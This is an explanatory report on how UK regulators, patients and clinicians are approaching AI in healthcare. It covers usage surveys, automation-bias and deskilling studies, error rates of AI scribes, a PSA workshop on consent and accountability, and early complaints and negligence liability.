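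Clinical errors or inaccurate output were the main worry for 42.8% of respondents, and legal liability was the main worry for 9.8%. About half (51.9%) were reasonably or very confident that they could use AI safely and legally. When the DDU asked what support would help, 51.5% wanted clearer regulation from the government or regulators, and 43% wanted training. Another defence organisation, Dental Protection, had called on the GDC in September to write clear guidance.

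*How do dental professionals really feel about AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure for AI use at work, around 40%, from a report by the dental supplier Henry Schein. Almost half of those who didn't use it had no interest in adopting it for clinical work. The DDU's figure could be higher because AI use grew during 2026 or because the samples differed. With 242 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

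The evidence on pharmacists is thinner. The Royal College of Pharmacy surveyed 141 of them in March 2026, 57% of whom worked in hospitals. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) reports that almost three-quarters had some concern about AI in pharmacy practice, while 49% felt positive about it. Some must have felt both. The sample was small and included few community pharmacists, so little can be concluded from it about community pharmacy.

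Good national figures are still missing for nurses, the largest UK professional group. The NMC surveyed its registrants about AI in 2026 and planned to publish the findings later that year. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells AI tools to clinicians, ran a global survey between December 2025 and February 2026. It found that 41% of 692 nurses used AI for work, compared with 57% of 2,065 physicians, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. The respondents came from 118 countries, so the gap between the professions is a better guide to Britain than either percentage.

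### Tools from employers and tools that staff choose

An employer can test and monitor the tools it supplies, but it may not know when a doctor types a clinical question into a personal chatbot account.

Of all the GPs in the Nuffield Trust survey, 13% used only AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So just over half of the GPs who used AI used at least some tools they had obtained themselves. Younger GPs did so more often.

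Of the 305 physicians who answered the RCP's question about personal AI tools, 69% used personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal AI scribe. People who never use AI probably skipped the question, so the 69% may overstate how common this is. But it represents about 210 doctors. Even if nobody else in the survey did the same, that would be 37% of the 571 who answered the question on how often they used AI.

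The GMC found that doctors using generative AI often did so on their own initiative, while those using diagnostic and decision support systems did so because their workplace had adopted them. So the most general-purpose tools, which usually are not approved as medical devices, often have the least supervision.

Employers have been slow to set rules. In the DDU survey, 58.2% of those who answered the question said their organisation had no restrictions or guidance on AI. According to Robinson, 65% of the NHS staff whom Heidi surveyed were largely working out how to use AI before their workplaces had formal guidance. GPs in the Nuffield Trust focus groups said that some integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services in England, forbade all use of AI while others encouraged it.

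Training is also scarce. In the RCP survey, 79% of physicians said they needed training in clinical AI tools, but only 6% said they had access to any. That often leaves the professional's own check of the output as the only safeguard. Most of the regulators' guidance depends on that check working well.

### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Researchers can measure it by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice.

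*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. Each clinician diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, for instance one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points.

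The researchers also tested a popular remedy, which was to show clinicians a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's answer. Some of the biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant areas, so an alert clinician could have spotted the problem. But accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than without the maps, and the difference could have been chance. This is a problem for guidance that asks professionals to understand and explain how an AI tool reaches its decisions, though heat maps are crude and a better kind of explanation might help more.

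Experience offers some, but limited, protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists at each level of experience classified correctly.

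| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But that group had only five radiologists, and they were choosing between categories of suspicion rather than deciding whether to treat anyone. Commercial software would also be wrong on fewer than the 30% of films in this study. A tool that is nearly always right does less damage overall but gives its users less reason to stay alert.

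Wrong advice from AI can mislead even doctors trained to use it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

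All three experiments used written or recorded cases, and the participants knew that no patient would be harmed. In a real clinic they might have taken more care, but they might also have been tired and running late. Either way, the experiments make it hard to assume that a competent professional who looks at an AI tool's output will usually notice when it is wrong.

The radiologist in the missed-cancer example may therefore have searched the X-ray less thoroughly, and been less likely to find the tumour, because the software had marked nothing. Asking radiologists to read the X-ray before looking at the software's marks might reduce this risk, but it would also save less time than the hospital hoped.

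### When clinicians get out of practice

A professional can only overrule a machine if they could have done the task reasonably well without it. Of the physicians who answered the RCP question on concerns, 52% named de-skilling. In the AMA survey, 88% of American physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those early in their careers were more concerned. These figures reflect physicians' opinions and don't measure the risk itself.

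Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether using AI makes doctors less skilled at colonoscopy, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors there then used the AI for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

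Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

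The main weakness is that doctors were not randomly assigned to become used to AI, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the result, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures each doctor did in a day. Three months is also a rather short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have still been able to find adenomas but grown used to waiting for the machine to point them out. That habit might reverse sooner than a real loss of ability, but until it did, the effect on patients whose doctors were working without AI would be the same.

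The study does not cover how many adenomas the doctors found while using the AI, so it does not show that the centres should have kept it out. Randomised trials of similar systems have generally found that they raise detection. Weaker unaided detection matters when the system fails, or when the doctor moves to a hospital without one. Regulators are used to setting standards for what a professional must be able to do, but they have seldom had to ask whether someone can still do it unaided.

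### Where AI helps

One of the strongest results in favour of AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

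Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. But in January 2026 the trial team reported in *The Lancet* that fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI against 1.76 with standard screening. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that fewer readings did not make screening less safe.

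The trial covered one country and one AI system, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Its design may explain part of the success. The hospitals used AI to decide which films most needed a second reader, rather than just adding it and telling radiologists to be careful.

Chatbots have a more mixed record. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

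This complicates the duty to check, because a human check can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that was better than they were at this task, perhaps because they dismissed good advice or did not know how to ask for it. Written cases make the task easier for the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far better, so the gap between model and doctor on such cases has probably grown.

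Results from working clinics are more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes in the background and interrupted them only when it detected a possible mistake. This kind of checking suits software because its attention does not lapse. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but there was no clear difference in how patients fared afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

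Doctors' own reports of benefit are harder to interpret. The GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) said that more than one in four doctors had seen improvements that helped them provide good care. AI and better patient information systems were among the improvements cited most, but many of these doctors meant "encompass", Northern Ireland's new electronic record system. The GMC's *SoMEP Barometer survey 2025 report* (2026) gives a response rate of 5%, or 4,606 replies, so the finding is weak evidence about AI in particular.

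### Scribes, their errors and the cost of checking

Most patients are likely to first encounter AI in their care through AI scribes. NHS England plans to build scribes into electronic patient records, and in July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on how medical device law applies to them, as Robinson reports.

AI scribes can save time, though less than the advertising suggests. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in California to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors also reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. The trial lasted only two months, and doctors might get faster with more practice.

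GPs in the Nuffield Trust focus groups mostly used the time they saved on notes to rest and cut their overtime, rather than to offer the extra appointments policymakers hope for. That may well be good for patients in the long run if it keeps GPs from burning out.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in AI-written notes. Clinicians compared the notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians rated 44% of these as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% should have been in the notes but the AI left them out.

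Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a British company that makes a scribe. The error rates are averages across 18 set-ups, some of which did much better than others, so a well-designed product should make fewer errors. Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, and the researchers argued that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by humans. Scribes therefore shouldn't be held to a standard of zero errors. But a scribe can add an examination that never took place, which is worse than a doctor misremembering something they heard.

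Suppose a practice has five GPs who each see 25 patients a day, and an AI scribe writes 20 sentences per patient. That makes 125 notes and 2,500 sentences a day. If 1.5% are wrong, close to the average that Asgari and colleagues found, the day's notes contain about 38 errors. If 44% of those errors are major, about 17 could affect someone's care.

How many mistakes go uncaught depends on the GP. The times and catch rates below are illustrative assumptions, and the times don't include correcting mistakes.

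| How the GP checks | Time per note | Errors caught | Wrong sentences left per day | Major ones left per day | Checking time per day, all five GPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the note | 30 seconds | 50% | 19 | 8 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Reads it closely | 1 minute | 80% | 7 or 8 | 3 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Compares it with the transcript | 2 minutes | 95% | 2 | 1 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

If GPs would otherwise take three minutes to type each note, the practice would spend six and a quarter hours a day on typing. Skimming the AI scribe's notes saves more than five of those hours, while comparing every note with the transcript saves about two. The practice therefore saves more time when its GPs skim, and a GP who is running late will feel pressure to do so at every appointment.

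The GP will also rarely see a reason to slow down. If the errors fall at random, about three notes in four contain no wrong sentence, so skimming a note will usually do no harm. A better scribe would make fewer errors but give the GP even less reason to read closely. If only one note in fifty had a mistake, few people would keep reading carefully enough to catch 80% of the mistakes.

Omissions are even harder to notice than wrong sentences, because they aren't on the page and the GP has to remember what the patient said. That is difficult at the end of a clinic with 25 patients. Checking each note straight after the consultation would help, and so would a scribe that linked each sentence to the part of the recording it came from. A practice can arrange for these checks and pay for such a scribe, but a GP using a free scribe on a personal phone probably has neither.

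## February to April 2026: what regulators and patients said at the PSA workshop

On 27 February 2026 the PSA held an online workshop where regulators, patients and members of the public discussed how to guide professionals who use AI. It had commissioned the workshop from Helen Smith, a nurse, and Jonathan Ives, who both research medical ethics at the University of Bristol. They wrote it up with two PSA staff in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026), which the PSA published on 29 April.

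Attendees broadly wanted the professions to share some high-level expectations and work out the detail separately, which is close to what the regulators promised in September. They disagreed about many other issues, including consent and blame.

### The case for one set of standards

Smith and Ives had been arguing for shared guidance since 2023, when they and their colleague John Downer wrote *Clinicians and AI use* (Smith, Downer and Ives, 2023), a paper about software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. They argued that professional codes are written for clinicians who work with passive tools and with human colleagues who answer for their own advice. This software is neither, so a rule that doctors must stop unsafe colleagues from harming patients doesn't cover when to overrule a program.

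Participants accepted that clinicians could stretch existing principles to cover AI, but thought the principles too general to be useful. For example, doctors must explain their decisions in a way patients can understand, which is difficult if nobody knows why the software recommended a treatment. If every clinician and hospital had to interpret such duties alone, patients with the same condition would get different care.

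That supports specific guidance, but each profession could still write its own. Smith, Downer and Ives gave several reasons for sharing it. Professions increasingly do the same tasks, such as prescribing, so separate documents could give people doing the same work conflicting instructions. Patients would find it easier to know what to expect, and educators could base their courses on one text. Smith, Downer and Ives therefore called for a single document from the regulators and professional bodies, perhaps with the trade unions. They wanted it to be loose enough to cover any such software but strict enough to define misconduct. Those aims are hard to reconcile, and the same difficulty came up at the workshop.

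In 2024 Smith and Ives drafted 15 items of possible guidance and asked 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals, how important each one was. They published the results in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025). Almost everyone (38 people) thought it essential to withdraw an AI tool suspected of posing a risk that nobody could mitigate. Opinion on consent was much more divided. The survey was a small pilot, and Smith and Ives did not claim it represented the wider population.

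### Who took part, and the five scenarios

Thirty-eight people attended the workshop: 17 service users, 16 people from regulators, four other interested parties and one person from an Accredited Register. Twenty-eight registers later joined the September promise, so the workshop is poor evidence of what the registers wanted.

Professionals who use AI were not represented. The organisers left them out because they had separate events with the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was advising the MHRA on new rules. The Professional Standards Authority's *Exploring the role of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists healthcare professionals among the participants, but Smith and colleagues, in a fuller account, state explicitly that professionals who use AI were absent. This is a serious gap, because much of the discussion was about how carefully busy professionals check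 an AI tool's work.

The PSA wanted answers to four questions:

- What should be in place for professionals to adopt AI responsibly?
- Who should be accountable for any harm in the scenarios?
- Who should find and fix problems in an AI tool before anyone uses it?
- How far should the focus be on no-fault learning rather than blame?

In the morning, attendees sat in groups with people from similar backgrounds and began with examples from Smith and Ives's draft guidance. In the afternoon, the organisers mixed the groups and gave each one a scenario, with 20 minutes to decide what guidance would help and another 20 to discuss responsibility. Attendees typed comments onto online noticeboards, facilitators reported back from the small groups, and the organisers recorded the main discussions without names. Some people had trouble moving between groups or editing the noticeboards, so the organisers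 kept the boards open for the rest of the day and accepted comments by email.

| Scenario | What happened | Whom attendees held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | A GP practice's AI tool rated a patch on her dark skin as low concern, and a clinician followed its advice. It was an early melanoma. The tool had learned mostly from images of lighter skin. | The developer keeps some responsibility after the tool is in use; no fixed rule for clinicians |
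| Sky, aged four | A student nurse used an AI monitor designed for adults. It did not flag a heart rate that was low for a child, and nobody checked the setting, so care was delayed. | The developer, for not building in a safeguard |
| Lewis, a radiographer | AI flagged a tumour on a CT scan where Lewis could see nothing. It gave no explanation, and the patient wanted treatment. | Mostly the developer, then the hospital; the practitioner only for ignoring guidance |
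| Angus | A dental clinic's AI phone system could not understand his accent, so he went to A&E. | Largely the developer, and partly the clinic for poor checks |
| Kai | An AI tool wrongly recorded suicidal thoughts. A busy social worker scanned the transcript briefly and filed the summary, which led to a distressing and unnecessary assessment. | The social worker, for the accuracy of the record |

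The last column gives the views of single groups or attendees, who did not vote. Attendees mostly placed responsibility with the developer or the organisation rather than the professional, except in Kai's case, where the social worker had signed off a record that was plainly wrong. They feared that professionals would otherwise become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. But nobody found a general rule for dividing responsibility, and several thought the division had to depend on the case. Some also wanted regulators to define "responsible", which could mean anything from logging a concern to paying for harm.

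Attendees agreed more readily that individual users could not be expected to find a tool's faults before it came into use. They also didn't trust developers to test their own products, and wanted independent checks by bodies such as the MHRA and NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. One group noted that social care has no equivalent body to check the tools social workers use.

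The scenarios probably encouraged this emphasis on faulty products. In four of them the AI fails, and in Lewis's scenario nobody knows whether it has. None shows a professional overruling a tool that was right, although clinicians may do that too.

### Existing standards or help with AI

Some attendees thought existing standards covered AI. The group discussing Kai's case compared the transcription tool to a dictaphone. Professionals have long dictated notes for somebody else to type, and they have always had to check the result. On this view, the social worker broke an existing duty to keep accurate records.

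Others answered that professionals can know their duty and still need help to meet it when they use AI. The dictaphone comparison gives them some support, because the same duty to check is harder to fulfil with an AI scribe. A typist mostly writes down what the professional said, so the professional checks their own words for slips. An AI scribe selects which parts of a conversation to record and may add something nobody said.

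Smith and colleagues concluded that regulators should start by helping registrants apply existing standards, and that entirely new principles were unlikely to be necessary. This position is milder than the one Smith, Downer and Ives took in 2023, and is roughly the approach the GOsC had already taken for osteopaths.

Some regulators may not be able to answer every question about their AI guidance. An attendee from one regulator said that practitioners who work alone often treat it as a substitute for a manager. The regulator had published guidance on AI but did not always have the expertise to explain what it meant in practice, and it referred some questions to bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office.

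### One definition of AI or rules for each technology

Attendees also disagreed about whether guidance on "AI" made sense. One argued that the term covers so many things that guidance on all of them could end up too general to be useful, and wanted regulators to address individual technologies according to their risk. Angus's phone system and Lewis's scan reader, for instance, have little in common. An instruction to form an independent view makes sense for a radiographer looking at a scan but would be meaningless for booking an appointment.

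Attendees who wanted common rules worried about inconsistency. One complained that NHS trusts were adopting whatever standards they liked, and another thought training would cost less if the whole UK took the same approach.

Smith and colleagues suggested that regulators do some of both, defining AI clearly but varying their expectations according to the technology and how professionals use it. This would follow the PSA's "right-touch" approach, which matches regulation to risk. Regulators might share a principle that professionals should check outputs in proportion to the harm an error could do, and each regulator could then explain what that means for a scan or a clinical note. Until regulators did so, however, professionals would have to judge the risk themselves.

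### Explicit consent or simply telling patients

Attendees felt strongly that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care. Murphy, a PSA policy adviser who helped write up the workshop, later said that patients should also know what they can do if something feels wrong. Attendees disagreed over whether professionals must ask patients for permission to use AI.

Attendees who favoured consent saw it as part of patients and professionals making decisions together. They argued that patients need to understand the risk of error, especially as some harms may take months or years to appear. But one attendee saw a danger in treating AI differently from other medical technology, and thought patients "should be informed and have choice" without having to give explicit consent. Others expected AI to become so ordinary that asking patients about it would seem odd, or doubted that patients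 could understand it well enough to give informed consent.

The pilot survey had found a similar split. Of the 42 respondents, 32 thought it essential or important that patients know about the use of AI, and 26 thought the same about getting informed consent. One respondent asked what would happen to patients who refused if no other treatment was available.

Official advice on AI scribes is also inconsistent. A month after the workshop, NHS England issued guidance on scribes for healthcare staff and data protection specialists, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows staff to rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care, but requires them to tell the patient at the start of the session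 and respect a refusal. NHS England expects that staff may eventually not need to tell patients every time if those patients already know the technology.

A year earlier, GPs had been told that consent "must be explicit and informed". *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), from GPCE, the committee that represents GPs in England, gave this different message in a summary of earlier NHS England advice. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, advises getting informed consent before using an AI tool that shares a patient's data with a third party, as many scribes presumably do. A GP who follows NHS England's advice could therefore be going against Medical Protection's.

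In practice the two approaches differ mainly when a patient says nothing, because implied consent lets the recording go ahead. That matters most for people who find it hard to object. Attendees were particularly concerned about patients detained under the Mental Health Act. Staff already make many small decisions for these patients without asking them. NHS England also wants staff to explain how a refusal could affect care, for instance by leaving less time to talk, and some patients may take this as pressure to agree.

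The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* expects doctors to get informed consent for AI in some specific situations. UK regulators could adopt a similar compromise, accepting a clear notice for a scribe but requiring consent for a tool that influences the choice of treatment. Smith and colleagues thought the existing standards on consent were adequate and did not suggest this change, but they thought professionals needed worked examples of how to apply the standards to AI.

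### No-fault learning or individual accountability

Almost all the attendees wanted professionals to learn from mistakes with AI instead of being afraid to admit them. If people hide a problem, the developer can't correct it and other clinics that use the same tool can't look out for it. One attendee thought no-fault learning was necessary to avoid stress and excessive caution.

But some attendees worried that a no-fault culture would encourage professionals to accept AI's answers uncritically. Sometimes a professional is at fault, or keeps making the same error. One attendee compared choosing an AI tool with choosing a medicine or a dressing, which practitioners already take responsibility for.

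The group discussing Kai's case reconciled these views by holding the social worker responsible for the record, but it thought that pressures at work might make a sanction undeserved. Fitness to practise is already supposed to work in a similar way.

Another attendee accepted no-fault learning in Sky's case because the child came to no harm, but thought it might not be appropriate if the child had been harmed. But the student nurse's mistake would have been the same either way, and a rule that depended on the outcome would discourage people from reporting the most serious incidents. Other attendees doubted that a no-fault approach could ever be complete, because injured patients can still sue.

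In its evidence to the National Commission that month, the Professional Standards Authority (2026) called no-fault reporting "essential", provided that professionals had worked within their competence and their regulator's standards and had used the tool as intended. These conditions are reasonable, but they could deter the people with most to report. Kai's social worker, who filed the summary after a brief look, might well not meet them and would have a reason to keep quiet. Regulators might get more reports if they also promised to count prompt reporting in a professional's favour.

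### Training, reporting and time to check

Attendees wanted training in AI to continue throughout a professional's career. Everyone would understand the basics when they qualified, then train in the tools they use. Regulators would set the general standard, professional bodies would add requirements for their specialties, and employers would provide training in particular products. Some suggested checking people's knowledge through revalidation. Others pointed out that staff already have heavy workloads and would need protected time to train.

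Training was also supposed to help professionals notice errors so that they could report them. One attendee said that people need to be better than the AI to know whether it is correct. That standard is hard to meet when a tool can outperform the doctors using it. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI still followed its wrong advice, which suggests that training alone won't be enough.

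Several attendees wanted a way to report AI problems similar to the Yellow Card scheme, through which the MHRA collects reports of side effects and faulty medical devices. They wanted it to be open to patients, families and carers as well as professionals, and they wanted warnings to quickly reach other services that have the same AI tool. In the pilot survey, 40 of the 42 respondents had rated reporting AI problems through a route such as Yellow Card as essential or important.

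The scheme already accepts reports about AI that is a medical device, and GPCE told GPs to use it whenever such a device makes an error. However, GPCE thought products that only transcribe speech were unlikely to count as devices, and Angus's phone system probably would not either. A wider scheme would have to cover tools like these. The Professional Standards Authority also wanted reports to distinguish, where possible, between faults in a product and mistakes by its user. This could be hard in cases like Sky's, where the monitor gave no warning about the child and the staff did not check its setting.

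Reports also depend on evidence. Once a professional has signed off an AI scribe's summary, NHS England allows the provider to delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. If Kai challenged the record a month later, there might be no recording or transcript to check it against.

Attendees' main concern about employers was that managers would use the minutes saved by AI to book more patients, leaving professionals responsible for outputs they had no time to check. Some suppliers and NHS organisations do see AI scribes as a way to fit in more patients. Pharmacy Business reported that a scribe can save two or three minutes per consultation, "freeing up more time for them to see other patients".

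One group thought guidance could help even if it added no new duty, because professionals could show it to an employer who was rushing them. This is a good argument for guidance that specifies what adequate checking involves, because a general reminder that professionals are accountable would give the employer no reason to allow more time.

### Shared at a high level, detailed for each profession

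Attendees broadly supported consistency between regulators, with more specific guidance for particular professions and uses of AI. They recognised that each regulator must work within its own legislation, which would make a single detailed rulebook difficult. The day began with Smith and Ives's draft of shared guidance, which may have inclined attendees towards a common approach.

Smith and colleagues said regulators could, for example, require professionals to make sure a tool is approved for the task, follow the instructions for its use, scrutinise its output "for face validity" and report errors. A duty to report errors would oblige employers to provide a way of doing so. The duty to scrutinise is rather weak, because face validity only means that an output looks plausible, and a false note about suicidal thoughts can look plausible to someone in a hurry.

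They also thought regulators should state publicly that AI tools must meet proper standards of safety and effectiveness before anyone uses them in care. Regulators of health professionals can't enforce this against developers, but a public statement would give professionals better grounds for refusing an untested tool.

The PSA had told the National Commission that the workshop aimed to develop recommendations. Smith and colleagues instead offered their findings only as a starting point, because some points needed further research. The PSA still used the findings in its contributions to the Commission, as it announced in *Who is responsible?* (2026).

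On 14 May, in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, Smith and Ives (2026) again called for unified guidance, so that patients could expect ethically consistent care from both a hospital cardiologist and a social worker in the community.

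## Mid-2026: the first complaints, and who answers for harm

On 6 July 2026 HSJ (2026), a trade journal for NHS managers, reported that professional regulators had received their first complaints about clinicians' alleged misuse of AI. The GMC received eight in 2025, each about a different doctor, and six in the first half of 2026, about five doctors. The NMC received four in 2025 and one in 2026 by the time of the report, all about different people.

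The GMC closed six of its eight complaints from 2025 at triage, the first sift, and investigated the other two. By July it had closed one of those investigations, and the other was still open. The NMC had taken one of its referrals to a full investigation.

These numbers are small. The GMC triaged 13,465 concerns about doctors in 2025, according to its *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*, and eight of them, or about one in 1,700, were about AI. There were 410,566 registered doctors that year. If a quarter of them used AI, as the surveys suggest, that is eight complaints for roughly 100,000 users.

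AI may harm more patients than complain about it, because patients have to know that somebody used AI before they can complain. A patient whose cancer was missed will complain about the missed cancer, and may never learn that software had found nothing on the X-ray. The hospital would know, but doctors' employers made only 190 complaints to the GMC in 2025, while members of the public made 10,717, according to the law firm Keystone Law.

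The figures don't show that complaints about AI are unusually serious either. The GMC investigated two of the eight it received in 2025, while only about 10% of all concerns got past triage. But at that rate, chance alone would produce two or more investigations from eight complaints nearly one time in five. Complaints about AI to the GMC rose in early 2026 while those to the NMC fell, so there is no clear trend. "Inappropriate use" is also a broad label, which could cover both a doctor who followed bad advice and one who pasted a patient's history into a public chatbot.

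The NHS has also received its first clinical negligence claims related to AI, according to HSJ's *All General Medical Council (GMC) articles*, an index of the journal's reporting. Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reports that the NHS received a record 15,236 new negligence claims of all kinds in the year to March 2026. More claims about AI may follow, because patients often take years to bring a claim.

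### What the GMC would ask about a wrong dose

The Medical Protection Society published two invented cases in June 2026. In one, from *Closing the AI liability gap*, a 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and her GP practice monitors the dose. She mentions a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting, now over. The practice enters her latest blood results into an AI system, which wrongly recommends a higher dose, and the GP follows the recommendation. A week later she is admitted to hospital with a bleed in the gut and needs surgery and intensive care.

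If her daughter complains to the GMC, staff deciding whether to investigate will now consider the seriousness of the concern, the context and the doctor's response, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*.

The injury was grave, but the GMC also looks at conduct. Repeated behaviour, such as accepting every dose the software suggested for a year, can make a concern more serious than a single bad prescription would. The GMC would also consider the GP's working environment, including whether the practice had chosen the software and how many other results the GP had to handle that day. It would then consider whether the GP had understood what went wrong and done something about it. A GP who had told the patient promptly, reported the fault and started checking doses differently would have a fair chance of having the complaint closed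 at this stage.

If the GMC did investigate, it would need the blood results, the software's recommendation and the GP's notes. If the case reached a tribunal, the panel would probably ask:

- What did the GP know about the patient that the software did not?
- Did the GP look at the blood results before accepting the dose, and should they have raised doubts?
- Was the software approved for setting warfarin doses, and had the GP trained in using it?
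- Had the GP ignored earlier mistakes or known limitations?
- What does the GP do differently now?

The answer to the first question could depend on the diarrhoea and vomiting. An illness like this can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a careful GP might repeat the blood test before raising the dose. If the practice had entered only the blood results, the software's recommendation would not have accounted for the illness, which the GP knew about. The GP would then have made a fairly ordinary mistake by ignoring the patient's history. If the practice had also entered the illness and the software had still given a plausible recommendation, the GP would have had less reason to suspect it, but would still have had a duty to think about the dose.

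The last question matters because the panel has to decide whether the GP is a risk to patients today. Even if it found that the prescription was a serious failing, it could conclude that a GP who had since changed their practice was safe to continue. A GP who blamed the software and said there was nothing to learn would be in a much worse position.

### The separate claim for compensation

The patient could also sue for negligence. The two processes could end differently because the GMC exists to protect future patients, while a negligence claim compensates someone for past harm. A GP could lose the claim over one careless mistake and keep an unrestricted licence. The GMC could also investigate a GP who approved hundreds of doses without reading them, even if no patient was hurt and there was no one to compensate.

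The NHS usually pays when its staff are negligent. NHS Resolution, which handles these claims in England, explains in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that its cover still applies when employees treat NHS patients with AI tools that their organisation hasn't approved. However, it does not pay to defend staff against criminal charges of gross negligence. Most clinicians are very unlikely to face such charges, but Smith and Ives concluded from their legal research that someone who followed an incorrect AI output could be held criminally accountable.

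English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. In summer 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how it expects the courts to approach such cases. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only harm that nobody intended. Because it is limited to private law in England and Wales, it doesn't cover the law of Scotland or Northern Ireland, or define professional misconduct.

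Judges may take notice of the taskforce's statement, but it does not bind them, because the taskforce is neither a court nor a legislature. Whittaker, one of the experts consulted on the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The taskforce's main conclusion is that existing law can deal with AI, and Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) note in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that the taskforce saw no need for reform. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and the law treats it as a tool that somebody chose to use. A patient must therefore prove duty, breach and causation, as in any other negligence claim.

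### Duty, breach and causation

The existence of a duty of care is rarely in doubt. The GP owes the patient this duty whether or not the GP uses AI. In a hospital, the NHS trust also owes patients a non-delegable duty, meaning one it can't pass on to anyone else. A trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its diagnostic tool was defective, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The trust is also liable for its employees' negligence. That kind of liability doesn't cover the AI's mistakes because it depends on another person having done wrong, and an AI system isn't a person, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

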